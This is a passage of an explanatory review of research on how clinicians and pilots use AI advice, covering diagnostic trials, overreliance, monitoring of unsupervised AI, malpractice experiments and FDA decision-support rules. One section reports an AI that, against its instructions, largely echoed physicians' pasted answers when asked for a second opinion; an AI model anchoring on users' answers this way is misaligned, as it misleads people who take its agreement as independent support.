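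| Physicians with the AI as second opinion | 146 | 82% |
| Physicians with the AI as first opinion | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better with the AI than physicians did without it. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (3.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and so could the AI's lead over the physicians who used it. The trial's abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, probably the median of 89.5%, not the average. With only 30 answers from the AI alone, the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage.

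On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the test closest to treatment, physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9% higher than those who saw it second (1.1 to 16). This is further evidence that showing advice early can help when the advice is good. Among the physicians who saw the AI second, scores on this part rose in 52 cases after they saw its advice and fell in 12, so the advice sometimes replaced a better answer.

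Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the collaborative design, since the model alone scored about as well as it had in the earlier trial. But they did not test an ordinary chatbot alongside their version. Their physicians also had more practice with generative AI, as only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers, so some of that group's improvement may come from looking at the case a second time.

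The trial also exposed a problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. Physicians in that group pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The model had instructions to complete its own analysis first, but its output suggests that it did not. The researchers compared the AI's lists of diagnoses with physicians' initial answers in a sample of 58 cases, half from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had received the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of cases with the physician's answers and 24% without them.

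Psychologists call this pull toward an earlier answer "anchoring," though they usually study it in people. In an AI, it removes much of the value of a second opinion. A physician who has missed a pulmonary embolism may take the AI's agreement as independent support for her diagnosis when the AI has largely repeated it. Dividing the work between physician and AI would avoid this, but it would be simpler for the software to send the model only the case, save its analysis, and then add the physician's answers for comparison.

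### What written cases leave out

The *JAMA* essay draws on comparisons with newer systems, some of which show much larger gaps between AI and physicians. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. A Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but those physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial did far better on that trial's cases with ordinary resources, so a comparison with isolated physicians probably exaggerates the AI's advantage in a clinic.

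Most of these tests used written cases, for which somebody had already gathered the history, examination findings and test results and decided that each was worth recording. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial assumed these skills and did not test them. If nobody has looked at the breathless man's legs, his record won't mention a swollen calf, and the AI may give a wrong answer with high confidence. A rule that assigns patients by the AI's confidence can't correct for this kind of omission.

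This reply is weaker against systems that question patients themselves. In 159 simulated consultations, assessors rated Google's AMIE favourably for history-taking 85% of the time, compared with 50% for physicians. This is evidence, though only from simulated patients, that AI can gather what a patient is able to tell it. Someone else still has to do the physical examination.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) reviews such comparisons and concludes that they show rapid progress in clinical reasoning but do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. The cardiologist Eric Topol made the same objection to the essay, according to Southwick. Emanuel agrees that few studies have taken place in real clinics and attributes this to a lack of rules on regulation, payment and liability. Those gaps make trials harder to run, but they are no reason to assume how the trials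 would turn out.

Better diagnoses may also fail to produce healthier patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points to decades of hospital programmes that improved some measured step of care without improving outcomes. His example is the randomised trial in Nairobi, which he describes as showing no effect on treatment failure, though "no proven effect" would be fairer. That trial tested clinicians working with AI, so its result also weakens the evidence for joint decisions. No comparable trial has yet tested AI diagnosing alone.

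### Failures that nobody is looking for

Dividing cases between clinicians and AI could raise average accuracy but still let through a few disastrous errors. Vaccaro and colleagues write of their own results that even where AI is more accurate and cheaper, it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very serious errors. In Emanuel's example, the physician corrects one of the AI's mistakes and adds ten of her own. Her review would still be worthwhile if the AI's mistake did more than ten times as much harm as each of hers. This could happen if the AI missed a heart attack and her mistakes were mostly unnecessary blood tests.

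Clinicians may not catch a dangerous AI recommendation. The intensive care physicians in the Imperial College simulation stopped most, but not all, of the grossly unsafe doses, and they also stopped many safe ones. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that patients cannot rely on a clinician as a failsafe. It describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care, while rejecting it means extra documentation and a risk to the patient if the AI was right.

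Some proposals let the AI work independently while people monitor it and take over unusual cases. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares the human monitor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. The monitor will not learn of an unusual case that the AI handles with high confidence. Hospitals could look for such cases by having clinicians judge a random sample of the AI's patients without seeing its answers. This would take far less work than reviewing every patient, and clinicians could not overrule the AI's correct answers for patients outside the sample.

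The sampling works only if the clinicians doing it stay good at the task. If the AI takes all the straightforward cases, new doctors may see too few to learn what a normal one looks like. Emanuel himself says health systems will need skilled doctors who can manage without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. A hospital that divides its cases would therefore have to reserve some for doctors to practice on, which would use up part of the time it saved.

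Most physicians also oppose the idea. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, who doubts that anyone with chest pain wants "to be treated by an LLM". eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a Sermo survey in which no physician wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight. Their opposition is a practical obstacle, but it doesn't show which arrangement is better for patients. Chest pain in an emergency department is also a poor test of this proposal, which makes most sense for narrow, repetitive tasks such as adjusting insulin.

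### Results that would favour division

A trial could compare the two approaches on one such task. In one group, clinicians would see the AI's answer for every patient and make the final decision. In the other, the AI would decide cases where its confidence was above a cut-off, and clinicians would decide the rest. The clinicians in the first group should have months of practice and regular feedback, because Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that joint decisions would be much better if people learned to combine the evidence properly.

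The case for division would be good if its patients recovered at least as well and got treatment sooner. The researchers should also look separately at the patients above the cut-off. If clinicians in the joint group overrule the AI for these patients and do more harm than good, their review is the problem that Emanuel and colleagues describe. If they prevent serious harm, the hospital should keep the review or raise the cut-off. The cut-off would also have to work at hospitals that did not help choose it, where patients and record-keeping differ.

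The rate of serious failures would be the hardest result to establish, because such failures are rare. If researchers see none among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that an unsupervised AI causes serious failures in fewer than one patient in 10,000, they would need to follow about 30,000 patients without seeing any, roughly three times the 9,691 enrolled in the trial of AI Consult in Nairobi.

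## Direct comparisons in trauma care and in the cockpit

The house-price experiment compared evidence with and without a prediction, but its participants were amateurs. Two experiments have made similar comparisons with professionals. In one, clinicians deciding how to treat injured children made their best decisions when they had both information and recommendations. In the other, airline pilots deciding where to land made their worst decisions when they had only recommendations, although that result is based on very few people.

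### Two minutes to decide on an injured child

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied trauma resuscitation, in which an emergency team stabilises a badly injured patient and decides what to do next. The team's leader usually stands at the foot of the bed and listens to reports from the ambulance crew and the examining doctor. The study focused on two of the leader's decisions: whether an injured child needs a blood transfusion, and whether the child needs brain surgery.

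The researchers began by asking 19 physicians at a children's hospital in Washington what they would want from an AI. Seventeen wanted treatment recommendations, and only three wanted to know how developers had built the model. They then showed nine physicians mock-ups, including one that separated the evidence for a treatment from the evidence against it, as Miller proposes. Several preferred the versions that highlighted abnormal findings and changes over time, and the final design highlighted both.

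Thirty-five clinicians from six US health systems then took part in an online experiment. Twenty worked in surgery, most of them residents. Each watched 12 videos based on real cases, in which a voice read out the ambulance report and examination findings in about 90 seconds. They had 30 more seconds to finish deciding. The researchers had picked cases that a statistical model rated as borderline for at least one of the two treatments. For transfusions, two physicians had reviewed the records and agreed on the right answer. For brain surgery, the researchers counted whatever the surgeons had decided for the child as the right answer, which assumes that the surgeons were right.

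Each participant worked under three conditions. The accuracy figures come from Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*, an article about the study.

| Condition | Cases per person | What the display added | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | Nothing | 55.8% |
| Information | 3 | A running summary that marked abnormal findings and changes | 56.3% |
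| Information and recommendations | 6 | The same summary, then a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment when the voice stopped | 64.4% |

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes, and 3 of the 12 recommendations each participant received were wrong. Drexel University puts the error rate at one in eight because it counts all 24 decisions, including those with no recommendation. The participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

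### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The researchers excluded one participant whose videos had failed, leaving 816 decisions. After adjustment for differences such as specialty, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), so the difference from no AI could be due to chance.

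The most important comparison here is between the two AI conditions, information alone and information with recommendations. Adding recommendations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.44, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.14. The difference is not significant, but that does not show that the two displays work equally well. If clinicians get 56.3% of decisions right with information alone, the interval corresponds to roughly 55% to 73% with recommendations added, so the recommendations may have added nothing or as much as 17 percentage points.

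To show that the displays are equally good, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, perhaps three points, and then find an interval entirely within that margin. They had only 204 decisions made with information alone, far too few for that. Information alone appeared to fail, but that result is also uncertain, because its interval includes 1.80, the estimated benefit of the full display.

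The combination also fell short of complementarity. The recommendations were right 75% of the time, so following all of them would have beaten the 64.4% that participants achieved. But the researchers chose the 75% figure, so the comparison can't show whether a hospital would do better to follow a real system.

### Most answers came before the advice

The recommendations arrived late for many participants. In about half of all decisions, participants gave a first answer after hearing the vital signs but before hearing the examination findings. In 134 of the 408 decisions in the recommendation condition, they had answered and moved on to the next case before any recommendation appeared.

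Participants had already entered 66 wrong answers when a correct recommendation appeared, and they corrected 15 of them (23%). When an incorrect recommendation appeared, they abandoned 2 of 31 right answers (6%). They were therefore more willing to change their minds for good advice than for bad, although the second percentage is based on only two cases, and some people might have changed their answers anyway.

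If the clinician in the example of 100 patients followed right and wrong advice at these rates, the result would be:

team score = 80 + 15 × 0.23 − 10 × 0.06 ≈ 83

This is better than the clinician's 80 but worse than the AI's 85. On these figures, late advice does little harm but leaves most mistakes uncorrected.

The corrections are also too few to explain the whole benefit of the full display, which was about 33 more correct decisions than information alone would have produced over the same number of decisions. Some of the difference may come from people who waited for the recommendation before giving any answer. But among the answers that participants settled on while the voice was still speaking, when the two displays were identical, 64% were correct in the recommendation condition and 55% in the information condition. Counting later-changed answers as participants first gave them lowers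 the 64% only to about 62%. The advice itself can't explain this gap, which may be chance or may have arisen because participants listened differently when they expected a recommendation.

Mastrianni and colleagues also detected no effect of whether a recommendation was correct. That would be odd if the advice strongly influenced the decisions, but only 102 decisions were assigned an incorrect recommendation, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

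The summary may help people who have time to read it. With information alone, answers that participants settled on after the voice stopped were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for earlier answers. Without AI, waiting made no difference. But participants chose when to answer, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

### Clinicians disagreed about the advice

Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve said they had ignored them. An emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it might be wrong, because it made the physician stop and think. A senior surgeon found such conflicts "discomfiting" and objected that many of these decisions depend on values, not data. One surgical resident felt more like a student of the AI than its supervisor, and expected that going against the AI would be harder with a real patient.

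Participants ranked both AI displays as more effective than no AI, but only the display with recommendations was significantly more popular than no AI. Few participants worried about the summary, which one resident expected to be fairly objective. Another pointed out that it could emphasise the wrong finding or play down something nobody had reported. Evaluative AI carries the same risk, and people who think a summary is objective are less likely to look for these errors.

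### Thirty-two pilots and a closed airport

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned one, for example because a passenger is ill. Pilots prepare for this even when nothing is wrong by keeping track of the weather and nearby airports. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one that built SepsisLab) tested software for diversion decisions with 32 professional pilots. Each flew alone in a simulator using one of four displays, with eight pilots per display.

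All four displays included a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. The baseline version showed only this table, and only after the emergency began. The recommendation version also opened only then, but it ranked the airports, marked up to three as recommended, and coloured possible problems yellow or red. The version with continuous hints let pilots use the table and its colours throughout the flight. It adjusted the colours when the emergency began but did not recommend any airports. The last version offered the hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

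The software gave each airport a weighted score on criteria that pilots could edit, such as remaining fuel. It did not use machine learning. The researchers told the pilots that it considered nothing outside the table.

The most informative scenario was a flight to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, the pilots learned that a power cut had closed the airport. The software recommended Hanover, which is the usual alternative and has good ground connections to Hamburg. But many other flights to Hamburg would be diverting there too, and the software did not account for traffic. A participant in an earlier study had experienced such a closure, and Hanover had filled up. If a pilot asked about traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was running out of room, so the pilots who chose it had not thought of the problem.

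| Display | Chose Hanover | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots given only recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover as pilots in the baseline condition. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39, so the true effect could be anything from none to very large. Zhang and colleagues call the increase significant (p = 0.02) because they used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. Pilots given only hints were four times as likely to choose Hanover as those in the baseline condition (0.56 to 28), and pilots given both were three times as likely (0.39 to 23), but neither increase was significant.

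### Six against four

Showing that hints cause less overreliance than recommendations requires comparing the two groups with each other, not just finding a significant result for recommendations and a non-significant one for hints. The difference between the groups is six pilots against four. If the display made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur about 30% of the time. The figure is about 16% for recommendations alone against the combination, where the difference is six pilots against three. The researchers would have needed about 55 pilots in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 75% and 50%.

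Later summaries are more strongly worded and make the matter seem closer to settled than it is. In their abstract, which the German research institute fortiss also publishes on its website, Zhang and colleagues report that continuous support allowed pilots to think more beyond the limits of the system, but they do not give the counts. In their conclusion, they write that such support makes it possible to show recommendations "with less overreliance". In the introduction to the trauma study, Mastrianni and colleagues cite the pilot experiment as one of the sources for their statement that information-driven support could avoid overreliance.

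The pilots' reasons weaken the case for hints alone a little further. Some pilots avoided Hanover without thinking of traffic, for instance because Berlin was closer. Only three pilots in the hints group mentioned traffic, the factor the software had left out, compared with two in the recommendation group and five each for the combination and the baseline. These counts are just as small, and a pilot who already preferred Berlin had little reason to discuss Hanover's traffic.

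The colours help explain why hints could mislead. Berlin's runways were slightly damp, which the software marked in red. Pilots without AI either dismissed the damp runways as harmless or didn't mention them. Many pilots with AI also considered the runways safe but found the red hard to ignore. "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," said one who had only the hints and was drawn towards Hanover.

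All three AI versions used these colours, so the study did not compare recommendations with neutral information. A red cell conveys a judgment about an airport, and a pilot who looks for the row with the fewest red cells can arrive at something close to a recommendation. Better hints might have produced a better result. For Hamburg, a useful hint would have been to consider where the other diverted flights were going.

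The other two scenarios can't add much, because nearly all the pilots chose the same airport in each. After an engine failure near Geneva, all but two diverted to Paris Charles de Gaulle. When a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe, all but one chose Casablanca. The researchers had expected pilots to resist Casablanca, because four pilots in a preparatory discussion had preferred to stay in Europe, but even the baseline group went there. The evidence on overreliance therefore consists of one decision by each of 32 pilots.

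### Faster decisions, with preparation off the clock

After the engine failure, pilots in all three AI groups decided faster on average than those in the baseline group, although Zhang and colleagues had expected hints to slow pilots down. The average difference was 85 seconds with recommendations (95% confidence interval −4 to 174), 99 seconds with hints (10 to 188) and 119 seconds with both (30 to 208). The three AI groups did not differ significantly from one another.

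In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but the interval again included zero (−6 to 170). Many of those with both had already picked Casablanca as the place to go if something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots with recommendations alone had to check the suggestion before they accepted it. When Hamburg closed, nobody was in a hurry and decision times were similar.

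The researchers started timing when the pilot opened the software or switched it to emergency mode, so planning done before that didn't count. This is reasonable in aviation, where pilots have long periods when little happens, but the hints may have moved some of the work earlier without reducing it. Unlike the baseline group, the pilots with hints also had the whole table before the emergency. A plain table available throughout the flight might have saved as much time as the coloured one.

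Preparation also has to suit the emergency that occurs. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine, and because the aircraft had moved in that time, they had to work out their position again. Before Hamburg closed, most had prepared for an urgent landing, but they then needed a convenient airport near their destination. Zhang and colleagues found that after such disruptions, pilots tended to start from the recommendation again.

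Pilots were as divided about recommendations as the trauma clinicians were. Of the 32 pilots, 17 found them helpful or suggested adding them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Everyone accepted the hints, although seven stressed that the highlights had to make sense. But 30 said the greatest benefit was having the information in one place, which even the baseline version provided.

### Why the two results differ

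The trauma researchers never tested recommendations alone, so their results don't show that recommendations work better than process-oriented support, which the cockpit results seem to favor. Everyone who received a recommendation in the trauma experiment had first been able to follow the summary, and most had already answered. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that both of their displays worked as process-oriented support, one with a late recommendation and one without. The closest counterparts in the cockpit experiment are the combination of hints and recommendations and the hints alone. The combination did slightly better there too, with three poor choices against four.

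The two kinds of intermediate help were also quite different. The trauma display repeated what the voice had said and marked what was abnormal, but it didn't compare treatments or point out what nobody had checked yet. The cockpit software compared every option with a list of criteria continuously, even before there was a decision to make. If the trauma summary had little effect, that may show only that experts gain little from a summary of what they have just heard. Mastrianni and colleagues propose showing what information is missing, and estimating how likely a CT scan is to change the recommendation and how long it will take. These additions would make the display much more like SepsisLab.

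The two studies also differed in time pressure. The trauma participants had about two minutes per case, and many decided before the evidence was complete. Other experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues review, all with people who were not experts in the task, suggest that hurried people tend to stick with whatever comes first. If they see the AI's prediction first, they move too little away from it, and if they give their own answer first, they move too little towards the AI's. The pilots who chose Hanover had plenty of time, so haste doesn't explain their overreliance, and giving people longer to decide would not necessarily prevent it.

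The researchers also measured different things. The trauma result is an average over many decisions, including both right and wrong recommendations, while the Hanover result covers only a case in which the recommendation was flawed. Recommendations can improve decisions on average and still make them worse in the flawed cases. If 5% of diversions involved a flaw like the one in Hanover, and the pilots' figures were accurate, recommendations would lead to about 31 additional poor choices per 1,000 diversions. They would be worth having if they prevented more than 31 equally bad choices in the other 950. The experiment couldn't show whether they would, because nearly everyone chose well in the other scenarios.

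### Hints first, advice later

Despite their differences, both experiments give some support to helping people while they gather information, then showing a recommendation once they have a view of their own. In the trauma study, only this arrangement clearly beat having no AI. In the cockpit, it had the fewest poor choices of the three AI displays and the fastest average decision after the engine failure.

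A plausible reason for this is that hints rarely contradict a plan outright, so a clinician who has decided too early can read a summary and notice only the findings that agree with her. A conflicting recommendation is harder to overlook, but it can challenge her only if she has already formed a view of her own. One pilot tried to make the software recommend the airport he favoured by editing its criteria, and reconsidered when he couldn't. Another compared the arrangement to good crew practice, in which the captain withholds his preference until the first officer has spoken, so that each can catch the other's mistakes.

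For the breathless man, the software might first mark his recent surgery and the missing D-dimer. The physician would then note her leading diagnosis before the software showed its own. If she had written "pneumonia" and its diagnosis was a clot, she would have a specific disagreement to resolve.

The evidence for this order is still weak, and some of it points the other way. Early advice did at least as well as late advice in Everett and colleagues' trial and in the one timing study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. Late recommendations may mostly reassure people. In the study of reasoning cues by Sivaraman and colleagues, all six fellows who saw a direct recommendation to take a patient off his second vasopressor agreed with it, but so did most of the fellows who had seen something else. In the trauma experiment, participants kept 51 wrong answers after seeing a correct recommendation.

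Waiting is also a problem when treatment is urgent, because a team may already be preparing blood that the child doesn't need by the time a recommendation appears. An earlier recommendation could prevent that, but the software would have less information and make more mistakes. The best time to give one probably depends on how fast the patient is deteriorating. A team that hears from the ambulance before the child arrives has a few minutes to prepare, much as the pilots did, and hints might be most useful then.

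### A trial that could separate the effects

A better experiment would give everyone the same information at the same time and vary only what the software adds. Five groups of trauma clinicians would be enough to separate the main effects.

| Group | While information arrives | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain record | No hints | None |
| Hints only | Abnormal and missing findings marked | None |
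| Early advice | No hints | As soon as the software can make one |
| Late advice | No hints | After the clinician states a plan |
| Hints, then advice | Abnormal and missing findings marked | After the clinician states a plan |

Clinicians in every group would state a provisional plan at the same point in the case, so the researchers could see who changed their minds and whether the new plan was better. The researchers should report decisions made with sound recommendations separately from those made with flawed ones. The flaws should include omissions like Hanover's traffic, because those are harder to notice than an absurd dose. Some hints should also be misleading, to test whether people catch a badly chosen highlight as often as they catch bad advice.

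The trial would need about 580 decisions in each group to reliably detect an improvement from 56% to 64% correct. With 24 decisions per person, as in the trauma experiment, that means about 25 clinicians per group, and more if one person's decisions tend to resemble one another. If one recommendation in ten were flawed, each group that received advice would see about 58 flawed recommendations, just enough to detect a difference as large as that between six pilots in eight and four in eight.

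The clinicians should work in teams, in a simulator, with a patient to examine and colleagues who interrupt. In real emergencies, clinicians must divide their attention between the software and everything else in the room, so a design that works only when people look at the screen might fail. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* describes 30 real trauma resuscitations in which doctors used a program called TraumaFlow. The teams neither carried out nor discussed 47% of its 74 recommendations, and the evaluators considered 16% inappropriate for the situation.

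For the same reason, the most promising designs would need a further trial in emergency departments. Sivaraman and colleagues warn in their critique of reliance research that tools offering a second opinion tend to fall short outside the laboratory. Hospitals would need to know how quickly children received the treatment they needed, how many had unnecessary transfusions or surgery, and how many died or were left disabled.

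The most useful comparison would be late advice with hints against late advice without them. If both groups did equally well, the combination's benefit would come from the timing of the recommendation, and designers could leave out the hints. If the hints improved decisions mainly when the recommendation was flawed, that would be the best evidence yet that supporting the earlier steps protects people from bad advice.

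## Responsibility for following or rejecting a recommendation

Software that asks a physician for her diagnosis before showing its own can store both answers. If she wrote "pneumonia" and the software then suggested a clot, a lawyer can read both years later. One surgical resident in the trauma experiment expected going against the AI to be harder with a real patient. The thought of defending the decision in court could be one reason.

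### What the stored advice adds

Suppose the software lists the breathless man's diagnosis as pulmonary embolism and recommends that his physician start an anticoagulant. The advice may be right or wrong, and she may follow it or reject it.

| Advice | Her response | What happens to him | What the stored advice adds to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | The clot stops growing and he recovers | Support for her decision, which she is unlikely to need |
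| Right | Rejects it | The clot goes untreated and he collapses | A correct warning, with the time at which she dismissed it |
| Wrong | Follows it | He has pneumonia, and the drug causes a serious bleed | A reason for what she did, but also a question about whether she checked it |
| Wrong | Rejects it | She treats his pneumonia and he recovers | Evidence of good judgment, which nobody is likely to read |

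The software changes the second outcome most. If her lawyer argues that the clot was hard to recognise, the patient's lawyer can reply that the hospital's own software detected it.

Courts also see a skewed sample of a clinician's decisions. If she rejects the AI's advice for 15 patients in a year, and is right about 10 and wrong about 5, the 10 correct rejections will seldom lead to a claim. The 5 wrong ones might, and a court that hears one of those cases learns nothing about the other 14 patients.

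Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* feared being blamed if psychiatric software flagged a patient as a suicide risk and their own assessment differed. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

### A harmful dose of chemotherapy

Negligence generally depends on whether a reasonable physician could have acted the same way in similar circumstances. Courts often judge this by customary care, so some legal scholars warned that physicians would risk liability if they followed unusual advice from an AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this warning on about 2,000 US adults.

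Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted the hospital's AI about a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

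Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely on independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The table shows the average ratings, where a higher rating means less blame.

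| Physician's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Accepts unusual advice | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejects unusual advice | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Rejects standard advice | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

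In the 2020 experiment, a physician scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose they gave than if it had recommended the other one, whether they gave the standard dose or the unusual one. Choosing the standard dose added only 0.68 points. Participants therefore gave the AI's recommendation more weight than customary practice, which is roughly the opposite of what the scholars had feared.

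The pattern held in the American repeat, but the effects were much smaller, at 0.42 points for the AI's support and 0.29 for the standard dose. Among the German physicians, the averages were 0.50 and 0.22. Only the German public gave more weight to the standard dose than to the AI's support (0.33 against 0.19).

In all four groups, accepting standard advice was safer than rejecting it for a physician worried about a lawsuit. When the advice was unusual, neither choice was clearly safer. Participants in 2020 judged physicians who accepted unusual advice somewhat more favorably than those who rejected it, but none of the three later groups rated the two choices significantly differently.

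These experiments cover only two of the four outcomes. The patient was always harmed, so the advice was wrong when the physician accepted it and, as Tobia and colleagues point out, right when the physician rejected it. Participants may have been reacting to a physician who rejected good advice, and might be more forgiving if the AI's dose would also have harmed the patient.

About a third of those who completed the 2020 survey failed its comprehension checks, and the researchers excluded them. This left four groups ranging from 284 to 401 people, so some versions of the survey lost many more participants than others. The results were similar when the researchers included everyone.

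### Missing what the AI found

The advice in those experiments was a treatment, whereas AI in radiology often marks a scan or reports that something looks abnormal. Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied how the public judges a radiologist who disagrees with such a finding. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

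Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case involved no AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the difference came from what participants knew about the AI.

Information about the AI's mistakes helped the radiologist. Some participants learned its false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, learning this rate reduced the share of participants who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. If he is correct, a hospital that records a tool's error rates is also collecting evidence that could help defend its clinicians.

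A second experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. The 282 participants considered a similar case, in which the AI correctly flagged a brain scan and the radiologist still reported no bleeding. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result displayed, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI's result and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did, a difference of about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

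The extra reading did not help this patient, since the radiologist dismissed a correct warning in both versions. Participants may have taken the reading as a sign of care, or as proof that the radiologist had formed an independent view. Either way, the result gives clinicians a legal reason to prefer designs that show advice only after the clinician has reached a conclusion. The result does not show whether those designs lead to better diagnoses. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a first reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

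### Mock jurors and real verdicts

None of these participants decided a real case. They read a short summary, whereas jurors in a US trial normally have to weigh testimony from opposing medical experts. Many real claims also settle before trial, although the verdict each side expects affects the settlement.

Tacconelli and colleagues say there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study directly. Until there are more, lawyers have to reason by analogy. *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*, which covers Canadian law, suggests that earlier rulings on other medical technologies could show how courts might treat AI. The experiments offer some evidence of how a patient's lawyer might present a stored recommendation and how well that might work, but they can't establish what the law is.

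They also measure only half of a physician's legal risk, because they start from a patient who has already come to harm:

risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of being found liable if harm occurs

Suppose that following the AI in a certain kind of case harms 30 patients in 1,000, and rejecting it harms 25. Suppose also that juries blame the physician for half of the harms when she follows the AI and three-quarters when she rejects it. These shares are close to those in Bernstein's brain-scan case, though real juries may behave differently. She would then be liable for harm to 15 patients in 1,000 if she followed the AI and about 19 if she rejected it, even though rejecting it would harm fewer patients.

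With those shares, rejecting the advice is legally safer only if rejecting it causes harm less than two-thirds as often as following it does. A physician who is very sure the AI is wrong can still reject its advice with little legal worry. The pressure to go along with the AI is greatest when she thinks it is probably wrong but isn't certain.

### One answer or a list of options

In the United States, the form of the advice affects whether software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some clinical decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions:

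- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used. The software should also point out missing or unexpected values in the patient's data. The agency excludes software for urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation.

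The dispute has mostly been about the third condition. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a "single, specific, selected output or solution" instead of a list, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* recounts. In *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, the law firm King & Spalding objected that the statute contains no such rule, and that the FDA had also ruled out risk scores. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics said developers had to invent alternatives even where guidelines pointed to one best treatment.

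The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026:

| Output | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of options | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| One recommendation | Device | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk score | Device | The same leniency can apply to long-term risk, but not to the risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |
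| Advice for urgent decisions | Device | Device |

One of the new examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA has kept its reading of the statute and is only choosing not to enforce it in these cases. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency also hasn't defined when a single option is "clinically appropriate".

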